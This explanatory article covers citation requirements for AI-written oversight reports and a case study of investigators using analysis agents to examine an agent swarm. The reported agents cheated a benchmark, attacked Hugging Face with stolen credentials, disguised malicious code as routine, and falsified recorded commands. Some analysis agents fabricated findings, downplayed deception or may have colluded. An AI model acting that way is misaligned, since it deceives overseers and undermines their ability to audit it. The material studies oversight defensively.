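# Requiring AI oversight reports to cite verifiable raw evidence for every claim

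## What does it mean for an oversight report to cite raw evidence?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often for hours and sometimes for days or weeks. Someone has to judge whether its conduct was acceptable, but the full record is usually too long to read, so developers and evaluators give it to another AI system and read that system's report. A citation requirement means that every claim in the report must quote the original record or point to a place in it, so that a person or a program can check the claim against the record.

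The record of a single run can be very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a software package for analysing long runs, built by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The paper demonstrates the package on an agent that had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If all of this were ordinary English prose, at roughly three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it.

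Overseers need such records for the three kinds of oversight that AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating after an incident. Monitoring now typically has one frontier agent review the actions and written reasoning of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor their internal agents: monitor models read the transcripts after the fact, and human reviewers then examine what the monitors have flagged. In the system that OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation all come before the human response.

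Pilditch and colleagues warn that tools of this kind risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". A citation requirement is meant to make the claims verifiable, even though most of the transcript will stay unread.

### Terms

The overseer is the person or team who decides whether an AI system's conduct is acceptable. A transcript is the stored log of an agent's instructions, messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs during a run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from British and American government institutes and several research groups, uses "log" more broadly for any record that an AI system's use generates, including timestamps and error codes. Raw evidence means transcripts, other logs, files and command outputs in their original, unsummarised form.

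An analysis agent is an AI system that reads other AI systems' records and reports on them. The term comes from the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For that investigation, analysis agents read about 1,300 transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. An oversight report is what an analysis agent writes for an overseer.

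A claim is one statement in the report that a reader can check on its own. A citation links a claim to raw evidence, either by quoting the evidence verbatim or by pointing to it, for example with a line number. The cited evidence supports a claim when it is enough to establish the claim in its full scope. Scope matters because the evidence often establishes only a narrower version of the claim.

### The procedure

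Written out as a procedure, the requirement has five steps:

1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Attach a quotation or a pointer to each claim.
3. Have a program confirm that each quotation exists in the record.
4. Judge whether the cited evidence supports the claim.
5. Have a person check some or all of the results.

The first step is to split the report into single claims, because evidence for one part of a compound sentence can make the whole sentence look supported. "The agent found the fault and repaired it" contains two claims, and a line showing the fault is not evidence of the repair. The analysis agent can write in single claims from the start, or another program can split its sentences afterwards.

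A program can confirm that a quotation exists by comparing strings of text, which takes almost no compute and gives the same result each time. If the report gives only a line number, the program can confirm that the transcript has a line 3, but not that the analysis agent read line 3 correctly. A quotation with a line number is stronger because the program can check both the wording and the location.

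Judging whether cited evidence supports a claim requires understanding both. When a report makes thousands of claims, the judge will usually be another language model. This still relies on a model's reading, which citations were meant to avoid, but the judge's task is far smaller than the analysis agent's. The judge compares one sentence with a few lines, while the agent had to work through millions of tokens. A person can also repeat any one of these comparisons in a minute or so if the lines make sense on their own.

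### A constructed example

The log below is an invention, much shorter and tidier than any real one.

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction to the agent: run the full test suite, then deploy |
| 2 | Command from the agent: run the tests of one module |
| 3 | Output: "38 passed, 2 skipped" |
| 4 | Command from the agent: deploy |

An analysis agent reads this log and writes in its report, "All tests passed before deployment," citing line 3. An overseer must separately determine whether the quotation exists, whether it supports the claim, what is missing, and whether the record is trustworthy.

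A program can confirm that the quotation exists by finding "38 passed, 2 skipped" on line 3. If the analysis agent had quoted "40 passed", the program would have caught the error without anyone having to review it. But a mismatch does not prove the claim wrong. If the agent had quoted "38 tests passed, 2 skipped", the comparison would fail because of the added word, even though the claim was correct.

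Line 3 does not support the claim, for two reasons. It shows that the test runner skipped two tests, and a skipped test has not passed. The count also covers only one module, which a reader can learn only from line 2. A judge who receives only the claim and the cited line may well notice the skipped tests but miss the narrower scope, so it matters how much of the surrounding record the judge sees. Dubois and colleagues suggest that, for people exploring transcripts by hand, a few turns before and after a moment of interest can be more helpful than the whole transcript. The same window would be enough here.

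Now suppose the analysis agent corrects itself and writes, "Before deployment the agent ran the tests of one module, of which 38 passed and 2 did not run", citing lines 2 to 4. The evidence now supports the whole sentence, but the report still omits that the instruction on line 1 called for the full suite and that the agent deployed without running it. The overseer would probably want to know this most. Checking each claim will not reveal the omission, because the report contains no claim about it. Somebody has to read the record with their own question in mind. Omissions can also arise earlier, if the analysis agent never opened some of the lines or nobody collected them. A report's coverage is the share of the relevant record that somebody collected and read.

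The record itself can still be misleading. Line 3 is text recorded as the output of a command. A test runner normally produces such text, but an agent that can run commands can also print "38 passed, 2 skipped" without running any tests, or rewrite the tests until they pass. With wider access, it might edit the stored log. In all of these cases the quotation would match the record, and a judge who saw only the transcript could find the support adequate. To check, the overseer needs evidence from somewhere the agent could not write to, such as a separate server's record of which tests ran.

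### Explanations and confidence scores

Analysis agents often include an explanation and a confidence score with a verdict, and readers can mistake either for evidence. The explanation is the agent's own account of how it reached the verdict, such as "The output shows no failures, so the suite passed" for the constructed log. The confidence score is the agent's estimate of the probability that its verdict is right, such as 0.95. Both are new output from the system whose reliability is in question, whereas a citation points the overseer to something that existed before the analysis began.

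In their advice on building scanners, Dubois and colleagues list explanations, confidence values and citations as separate outputs with different uses. A scanner is an automated search of transcripts for a given behaviour, by text matching or by a language model. They recommend that a model-based scanner write its explanation before it assigns a grade, partly because this exposes confusion in the instructions. A confidence value can help separate clear cases from unclear ones, though they caution that models may be poorly calibrated, so verdicts given at 90 per cent confidence may not be right 90 per cent of the time. They recommend citations because scanners sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript. Forcing the scanner to cite the relevant section, for instance by line number, "helps reduce these false claims" and makes human review easier.

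So part of the expected benefit comes from the writer's side, before any overseer has checked the report. This is working advice from people who build such tools. They describe their design practices as considerations rather than universal rules and call for systematic research into some of them, so their recommendation doesn't imply a measured effect.

Agreement between repeated runs can mislead in the same way as a confidence score, because a model that wrongly labels a skipped test as harmless will probably do so every time. In the demonstration by Pilditch and colleagues, one model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity, and all five labels matched for 474 of them. The researchers treat this as a sign of stability and say it does not show that the labels are correct, which would require a comparison with independent human labels or some other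 outside standard.

In practice, explanations often mix cited evidence with the model's own reasoning. Inspect Scout, the open-source library that Dubois and colleagues use for their examples, automatically requests explanations that cite messages. An overseer can check the cited messages against the transcript, but must judge the reasoning that connects them to the verdict as an argument.

### Where the idea comes from

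The fullest definition of support comes from research on attribution, which studies whether sources back up the text that language models generate. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier work measured this inconsistently and proposed a common standard, "Attributable to Identified Sources".

In its simplest form the definition applies to a standalone proposition *s*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once someone has specified a time *t*. The pair (*s*, *t*) meets the standard if and only if two conditions hold:

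- The system provides, along with *s*, a set of parts *P* of some underlying corpus *K*.
- A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* relative to *t*.

For an oversight report, *K* is the raw evidence and *P* is the cited lines. Most people would accept "According to line 3, 38 tests passed" but not "According to line 3, all tests passed." Under the first condition, a true sentence with no citation fails, even if a reader could easily have found the evidence. Whoever applies the test chooses the level of confidence, and so decides how strict the test is.

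Most sentences depend on context for their meaning. A reader can't test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues therefore evaluate an explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but states the missing context, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out." Claims taken from an oversight report need the same treatment. "It then retried with other credentials" must name the agent and the point in the run before a judge can compare it with the evidence.

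Their experiments with human annotators suggest that the judging has to be strict. Annotators first decided whether they could understand the generated text without seeing the source. Rashkin and her co-workers found this crucial, because people who can see the source may use it to fill in what an ambiguous sentence lacks. The annotators then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the text. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail all counted as failures, and an output failed if any span was unsupported.

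Five people judged each example because some cases are hard even for careful readers. In one of the paper's illustrations, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the sentence being judged says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The total is correct, but to verify the sentence, the reader has to add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy. An overseer who has never used a test runner would have similar difficulty checking a claim against test logs.

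The definition deliberately leaves out the quality of the source. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and avoid absolute judgments of factuality, so a forged line 3 would satisfy their test as well as a real one. The test covers only some omissions. Missing context counts against a sentence when the sentence misrepresents the source as a result, but the test does not penalise a report for not mentioning line 1.

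Earlier debate experiments also checked quotations automatically. In these experiments, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who cannot read the underlying text, and a program marks which of their quotations match the text word for word.

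## What happened when investigators relied on AI to read AI transcripts?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

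Three people then had to explain what these agents had done, and they learned most of what they knew from reports that other agents wrote. They asked for evidence with those reports and checked what they could by reading it themselves.

### The team and the data

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth.

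The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice after they raised doubts about how complete their data was.

| Visit | Main data | State of the team's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, later about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Too unsure about the data to draw confident conclusions |
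| 5 to 6 August | The same 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Knew the main kinds of message and more about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the same entries | Could trace the large joint projects and the agents that coordinated them |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Reassembled, they made up over 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, Reed Albergotti (2026) compares them to about 10,000 typical novels. At 90,000 words a novel, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 60,000 hours, or thirty years of full-time work. The comparison probably understates the transcripts' length, because it implies slightly less than a million tokens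 per transcript.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the team's limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to process 10,000 novels in about three minutes.

### How the analysis worked

Greenblatt explains on X that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at once. The agents therefore often managed large nested trees of sub-agents, which read parts of the record and reported upwards. A finding could pass through several models before a person saw it, and Greenblatt suspects that the agents had trouble getting informative analysis from their sub-agents.

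The most systematic part of the work was a set of twelve scanners, or "sweeps", which covered the whole transcript set and looked for behaviours such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. METR describes the procedure in its methodology appendix:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts one context window at a time (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour.
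2. For each entry it wrote an explanation, a subcategory where one applied, and an importance rating from 1 to 5 with a justification.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and random samples of the others. It also searched some of the transcripts, and sometimes had a sub-agent read one in full.
4. The analysis agent wrote up how common and how important the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy cases.

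The entries listed in the first step work much like citations, and the investigators could look them up. Checking them was most practical when a sweep returned few hits. For example, the search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten. METR counts between three and six of those as real, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

The investigators also read many board messages and some chunks of transcripts. Analysis agents had picked most of these chunks, but the team also read some random ones and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out. Greenblatt says that the team did its best to check the most important claims by hand, and tried to get the agents to present their argument and evidence clearly enough for a person to check whether it made sense.

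Some kinds of results were much easier for the team to check than others. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so an analysis agent wrote a script that estimated them from moments when an agent in the incident had seen a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date. The team tested the script by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes of the known time. Known times tend to cluster, so the test gives little evidence of accuracy in stretches with few of them, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by a few minutes at most.

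The investigators checked other results much less. Analysis agents tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. METR published the figures but warned that the team had not had time to inspect the classifications in detail. A different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the board's messages by project at the last minute, and nobody on the team had time to see exactly what context it received with each message. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

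### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it made an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. METR gives both as examples from a larger number of errors and poor judgement calls.

Requiring quotations might have exposed the invented differences, though an agent can also quote one real line from each set and call the contrast a pattern. The requirement would have done little to catch the missing data in the figure, because every data point in the draft could still have had a correct reference.

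A third case involved a failure of judgement. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository as a draft pull request (a proposed code change). It titled the request "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as temporary, as if it were a routine test. The analysis agent's write-up did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls the analysis "substantially misleading".

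The investigators then had another analysis agent review the episode, and it softened the account further. It suggested the original write-up may have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. "The board" meant the other agents on the message board. Albergotti likens this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

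A link to the approving message would have let a person see at once who had given the approval, though it would not have improved the reviewing agent's reasoning. The episode also counts against using one agent to check another when both are likely to miss the same things. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators worry that this made their view of the agents' deception too charitable and made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They saw no outright lie in either account of the pull request and have no specific evidence that either agent played down the deception on purpose.

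### Why spot checks were hard

Although the investigators had the raw record and the analysis agents supplied snippets from it, METR says that the team had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent in practice". The agents' reports were long and often hard to understand, and they frequently did not highlight the most important findings. Anyone checking them first had to search well over a thousand pages for the claims worth checking.

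The evidence was also hard to read. In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra explains that the agents wrote their messages as the names of directories in a file system, which limited their length. The first message on the main board was:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

"PHASEONE" came from the name of the program the agent was supposed to attack, and the code after it identified the bug to use. "No consumer" meant that nothing else in the program used the output the bug affected, so the agent had concluded its task was impossible. Suppose an analysis agent reported, "The agent asked for help because it believed its task was impossible," and cited this message. The quotation would be exact and the claim true, but a person who had only the message could not tell whether the claim was true.

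The investigators themselves at first misread "PHASEONE" as a phase of one of the large joint projects. They learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to a later agent that had taken over from the board's founder and coordinated much of the work. The investigators had seen the right text but misunderstood what it referred to. They also quote a message about a way to "bind" a "forge" and state in a footnote that they do not know what this means.

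The team did much of its writing away from OpenAI's offices, where it had no access to the raw data, so it could not check some details. The investigators quote one snippet of reasoning but lost track of which agent produced it. In another case, an agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and the analysis left it unclear whether anyone had confirmed that the experiment went ahead. The team added this anecdote off site and could only note the gap. A transcript and line number stored with each snippet would have identified the agent in the first case, but resolving the second would still have required access to the transcript.

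### The investigators' own assessment

METR expects that the analysis still contains errors that nobody has caught. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes and written more useful and better calibrated reports. Changing the agents' instructions improved the results somewhat, but the team is still less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

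METR says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available, and that AI let the team understand the incident dramatically faster. This is hard to dispute given the length of the transcripts alone.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, "semi-jokingly" called the effort a "slop-vestigation". He describes the analysis agents' output as often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The team learned some of what it now considers central only on its last visit, and in many cases didn't reach a decent understanding until the final day. Before then, Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the investigators knew that the agents under investigation gave each other orders and vetoes but could not tell whether these had any effect or were "some sort of weird play-acting". With a nearly complete set of transcripts,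 they could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so follow a project from proposal to result.

Still, Greenblatt thinks the team worked out the overall story and got a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned on some important topics, such as whether they knew their conduct was unwanted. He worries more that AI systems' ability to pursue big, misaligned projects is growing faster than their ability to help people understand those projects. One incident can't establish such a trend, but he points out that this one was relatively easy to investigate because the agents reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people, and that future incidents may involve far more activity.

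Another mitigating factor, according to Greenblatt, is that the team had no strong reason to expect the analysis agents to sabotage the investigation. But METR says the team was "not robust" to deceptive analysis agents. Its investigators noticed no specific case of lying but are not confident they would have detected one. Cotra says the team would have found it very hard to notice if the model had simply tried not to bring up the most concerning material.

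### The critics' objections

Albergotti treats the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people can counter dangerous AI with AI of their own, and writes that the idea "came up short". He concludes that society has invested far too little in tools for monitoring AI, and that enough investment may require government-sized support. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) draws a similar lesson, that AI may be becoming too complex for people to audit directly. Both are fair readings of the errors, but the case doesn't clearly show how much the weak analysis agents were to blame and how much the shortage of people was. Albergotti notes that the team was too small and had too little time. Thirty investigators with six months could have checked many more of the same agents' claims.

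The writer Robin Sloan (2026) argues in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* that a model reading documents to answer questions returns answers to those questions, whereas a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. This would be true even if every analysis agent were honest. The investigation partly supports his argument. An early sweep for deception missed that agents had falsified some of the commands recorded in their transcripts. The team found examples in follow-up work and only then wrote a sweep for tampering, which also missed several cases. The investigators also had an agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up. Delegated reading can therefore find things nobody asked about, but here people had to do a lot of sorting to benefit from it.

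Sloan also objects that a sneaky model, asked to search the transcripts of its "cousins" for misdeeds, could report that it found none. GPT-5.6 Sol was reading transcripts of an incident in which it had itself taken part. METR estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and most of the rest came from an internal OpenAI model. METR raises the same problem, noting that Sol had cooperated with other agents in conduct that it knew was unwanted and that reading the transcripts might have made collusion more salient to it.

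*How good are slop-vestigators?*, a later benchmark, offers some evidence on whether models cover up for other models from the same developer. It gave models the logs of another incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents had colluded through a message board on an online wiki, and compared their reports with one by human investigators. The best models covered about half of the human findings under the benchmark's scoring. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from inside an AI company. This was still true when the researchers altered the logs to make the swarm look like Anthropic's, which suggests a general tendency to avoid naming a company more than a bias towards OpenAI. The test can't rule out such a bias, however, because a model might have recognised its own family's writing style even after the researchers changed names and network addresses.

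Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but it may not always be possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request in the benchmark. METR's team had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse hindered the analysis of an attack. OpenAI gave the team a version without those safeguards, which an outside investigator could not have arranged alone.

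## How are citations produced and checked automatically?

METR's investigators checked their analysis agents' claims by hand, as far as time allowed, but software can do part of this work. Most of the methods come from research on systems that answer questions from web pages and documents, but an analysis agent reading transcripts has much the same task.

### Producing citations

One method is to add citations after the model has written its answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, using ALCE, their benchmark for scoring citations automatically. ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and a search program then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. On one set of questions, the citations fully supported only 26.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 73.6 per cent when ChatGPT read five passages first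 and cited them as it wrote. The answers from memory were almost as accurate, but often no available passage was similar enough for the program to find a match.

An analysis agent should do better because it has read at least some of the record before it writes. The bigger worry for an overseer is that a search run afterwards looks for lines that agree with a conclusion the agent may have reached for other reasons. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that instead trace a finished sentence to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns. In principle this comes closer to showing what the model relied on, though it needs a second round of processing.

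A later comparison favours adding citations after the text is written. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) tested four methods of each kind, nearly all on the same small Llama model. Human raters found that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78 per cent of outputs with citations added afterwards, and in 69 per cent of those with citations produced during writing. This conflicts less with the ALCE result than it seems to, because some of the post-hoc methods retrieve evidence and verify each citation in the second pass. The paper's automatic scores are harder to interpret. On one dataset it reports 94 per cent "correctness" for a method that found 27 per cent of the right sources, which is hardly possible under the paper's own definitions.

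Another design makes the model choose its quotations before it writes. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 browsed the web by issuing text commands. When it issued the command "Quote" followed by some text, the software checked whether that text appeared on the current page and, if so, saved it with the page's title and domain. After browsing ended, the model received only the question and the saved quotations, and wrote its answer from them.

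An analysis agent could work the same way, with one model collecting lines from the transcript and another writing the report from those lines alone. The overseer would then have the same evidence as the writer, but the writer would lose the context around each line. When Gao and co-workers gave ChatGPT short extracts from ten passages instead of five full passages, its answers became slightly more accurate, but the share of fully supported sentences fell from 73.6 to 65.3 per cent.

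GopherCite, the system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), writes the claim, the document's title and a quotation as one string, with special characters marking where each part begins. After brief training, the model quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time. The software can prevent the remaining errors by restricting the model, while it writes a quotation, to words that continue an exact passage of the source.

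This guarantees the wording of the quotations but not their relevance. When an early version that relied on prompting generated quotations under this restriction, raters found only 20.7 per cent of its answers to explanatory questions both plausible and supported. A baseline that attached the most similar sentences from the source scored 42.1 per cent, though it also chose its answers differently. GopherCite writes the claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the evidence reflects why the model made the claim.

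The model can also output a pointer to a passage in the source, and ordinary software then copies the text from that location, so the model doesn't have to retype it. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern as "Deterministic Quoting". Willison says that it used to take sophisticated prompting and complex code, and that a function built into Anthropic's Claude models now handles the difficult parts.

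Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes how its citation function works. Software splits a document into sentences, Claude marks the sentences it is citing in a standard internal format, and the software converts these marks into a location and the exact text. For transcripts, developers can define their own blocks, such as one message or one command output each, which the software will not split further. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, but not that every claim will have a citation. It reports that in its own tests the function had higher recall and precision than prompting Claude to cite. If a developer asks for only JSON output, the response may contain few citations or none.

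With pointers, an analysis agent can still cite the wrong line, even though the software copies the text exactly. If the agent means line 3 and outputs "4", the software will insert a genuine but irrelevant line, and a check that the line exists will pass. A retyped quotation alongside the line number would expose the error. Without one, it matters more to check that the cited line supports the claim.

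### Checking that a quotation exists

The strictest test accepts a quotation only if it appears in the record character for character. This rejects many otherwise accurate quotations, because models often change line breaks, repeated spaces and the shape of quotation marks when copying text. A program can standardize these details in both texts before comparing them. It should preserve differences that can affect meaning, such as capitalization, which can change what a command does.

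Quotations with ellipses need their own rule. Checkers usually split the quotation at each ellipsis and look for the pieces in order. If an agent wrote, "I did not delete the backups," a report could quote this as "I did … delete the backups" and pass the check, because both pieces appear in order in the same message. Requiring a minimum length for each piece would catch this case, and showing readers the omitted words would let them catch more.

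To find near matches, programs often count the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, a measure called Levenshtein distance. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used it to build questions that had no correct citation. Naboulsi searched four databases to check that the work each question asked about did not exist, and rejected any candidate whose title was within three edits of a real one, so a false match led only to a discarded question.

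In an oversight report, a false match would let an altered quotation pass the check. "40 passed" differs from "38 passed" by only two characters, and "exit code 1", which usually signals a failure, differs by one from "exit code 0", which signals success. Tolerant matching can still help find the line the analysis agent probably meant, so that the program can show the original wording instead of accepting the agent's version.

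An exact match is not enough to verify a very short quotation. "OK" may occur thousands of times in a transcript, so finding it somewhere is no evidence that the agent read the right line. The program has to compare the quotation with the text at a stated location, much as WebGPT's software searched only the page that the model had open.

### Checking support

The standard tool for judging support is an entailment model, which tests whether one text, the premise, establishes another, the hypothesis. In ALCE, a program joins all the passages that a sentence cites into one premise and uses the sentence as the hypothesis. The model receives only these two texts, not the rest of the document, and returns 1 for support and 0 otherwise.

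Gao and colleagues found that these verdicts matched human judgements 85.1 per cent of the time on whether the cited passages fully supported a sentence, and 77.6 per cent of the time on whether a particular citation contributed. One source of error is partial support, which a model that can only return 1 or 0 cannot express.

General-purpose language models can give finer verdicts. In *CompareDR* (2026), the judge chooses among supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. It must preserve conditions, dates and denominators, and must not treat a failure to obtain a source as a contradiction. It gives a separate verdict on whether the claim is true on all the available evidence, and support from other sources does not improve the verdict on a bad citation. The judge must also ignore any instructions inside the sources, which matters for transcripts because an agent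 under investigation may have written text that would influence the judge.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, measured how such judges err. They generated a long report on 25 topics, planted errors in about 60 per cent of its cited claims, and extracted 624 pairs of a claim and a web page. In one pair, the altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as infinite. Eight models then received each claim with its page's text and returned 1 or 0 with a written rationale.

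The judges caught most planted errors, rejecting on average about 86 per cent of the claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those that reversed the source's meaning. They were much worse at accepting good citations. Even GPT-5.4-mini, which made this mistake least often, rejected 18 per cent of the supported claims, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 per cent. Price did not predict accuracy, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) likewise notes that small specialised verifiers can match large judges at much lower cost.

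False rejections matter most when nearly all claims are good. Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 lack support. A judge that caught all 50 and wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the others would flag 221 claims, 171 of them wrongly. These error rates may not carry over to transcripts, since they come from one deliberately difficult document and from models that their developers have since replaced. But anyone using a judge as a filter should measure both kinds of error, because a judge can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false alarms.

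### Citation recall and precision

ALCE combines the verdicts into two scores. The function φ(*p*, *s*) equals 1 if the entailment model finds that premise *p* supports claim *s*, and 0 otherwise.

- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that have at least one citation and for which φ(all cited passages together, *s*) = 1.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported claim and are not irrelevant to it. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the claim alone, φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, and the claim's other citations support it without *c*, φ(the others, *s*) = 1.

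To see how this works, extend the constructed log from earlier by two lines. Line 5 is the output "version 2.4 live", and line 6 is the agent's message to the user, "Deployed. All tests passed." An analysis agent then writes a report of five claims:

| Claim | Lines cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction called for the full test suite. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
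| The agent ran the tests of one module, and 38 passed. | 2, 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Version 2.4 went live. | 1, 5 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| All tests passed before deployment. | 3, 4 | No | 0 of 2 |
| The agent told the user that all tests had passed. | None | No | 0 of 0 |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 60 per cent. Four of the seven citations count, so precision is about 57 per cent. Lines 2 and 3 both count because it takes both to support the second claim. Line 1 does not count for the third claim because line 5 is enough to support it. The last claim is true, and line 6 would prove it, but it scores 0 because it has no citation.

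The treatment of partial support is awkward for oversight because the score can favour an agent's own account over direct evidence of what it did. Suppose the agent under investigation had also written a status message repeating the whole second claim, and the report cited this message along with lines 2 and 3 (the command and its output). By the definition above, lines 2 and 3 would both count as irrelevant, because neither is sufficient alone and the message is sufficient without them.

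Omissions also don't lower either score. A report containing only the first claim would score 100 per cent on both. Gao and co-workers tested two similar shortcuts, in which a system copied either the entire top search result or only its first two sentences, and cited that result. Both earned almost perfect citation scores. ALCE's fluency measure exposed the first shortcut, and its comparison with a reference answer exposed the second. An overseer usually has no reference answer, because the purpose of the report is to find out what happened.

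Researchers still use these measures, but not always in the same form. *Wyvern* (2026) applies ALCE's formulas almost unchanged. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge first decides whether an uncited sentence needs a citation, and a citation counts towards precision if it supports some key points of the claim. Under that looser precision rule, lines 3 and 4 would probably count for the fourth claim, which would raise the constructed report's precision from 57 to 86 per cent. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

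Recent methods still have much room for improvement. On ALCE's questions, the strongest method Saxena and colleagues tested for adding citations after writing scored 42 per cent on their combined measure of precision and recall, and its counterpart for citing while writing scored 21 per cent. Longer research does not necessarily help. Leung and colleagues cite an earlier test of 14 models in which the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42 per cent as tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

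### A worked case: FinVeriQA

Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, describe an assistant that answers questions about companies from their official filings and live market data. It contains an evidence gate, a program that blocks or removes claims whose citations fail an automatic check. An answer goes through five steps:

1. Agents collect evidence, and each item gets an identifier that shows its type: N for a computed note, P for a passage, Q for a price quote, H for a headline and F for a section of a filing.
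2. Python code calculates every figure and records it in a note, for example that quarterly revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6 per cent on the previous quarter.
3. A small language model, Mistral-7B, writes three to six sentences from the notes and passages, with instructions to cite identifiers and copy numbers exactly.
4. The validator accepts the draft only if every cited identifier exists and every number in the draft appears in the notes.
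5. If the draft fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the program fills in a template from the notes.

The language model does no arithmetic because it is bad at it. In a separate test, Mistral-7B solved 29 of 100 financial calculations, while the Python code solved them all. The validator rejects any number that is missing from the notes, even if it appears in a cited passage, but it does not check what the number refers to. For example, one note in a test run gave a 31.5 per cent rise in revenue over a year, and a draft that called this a rise over one quarter would have passed.

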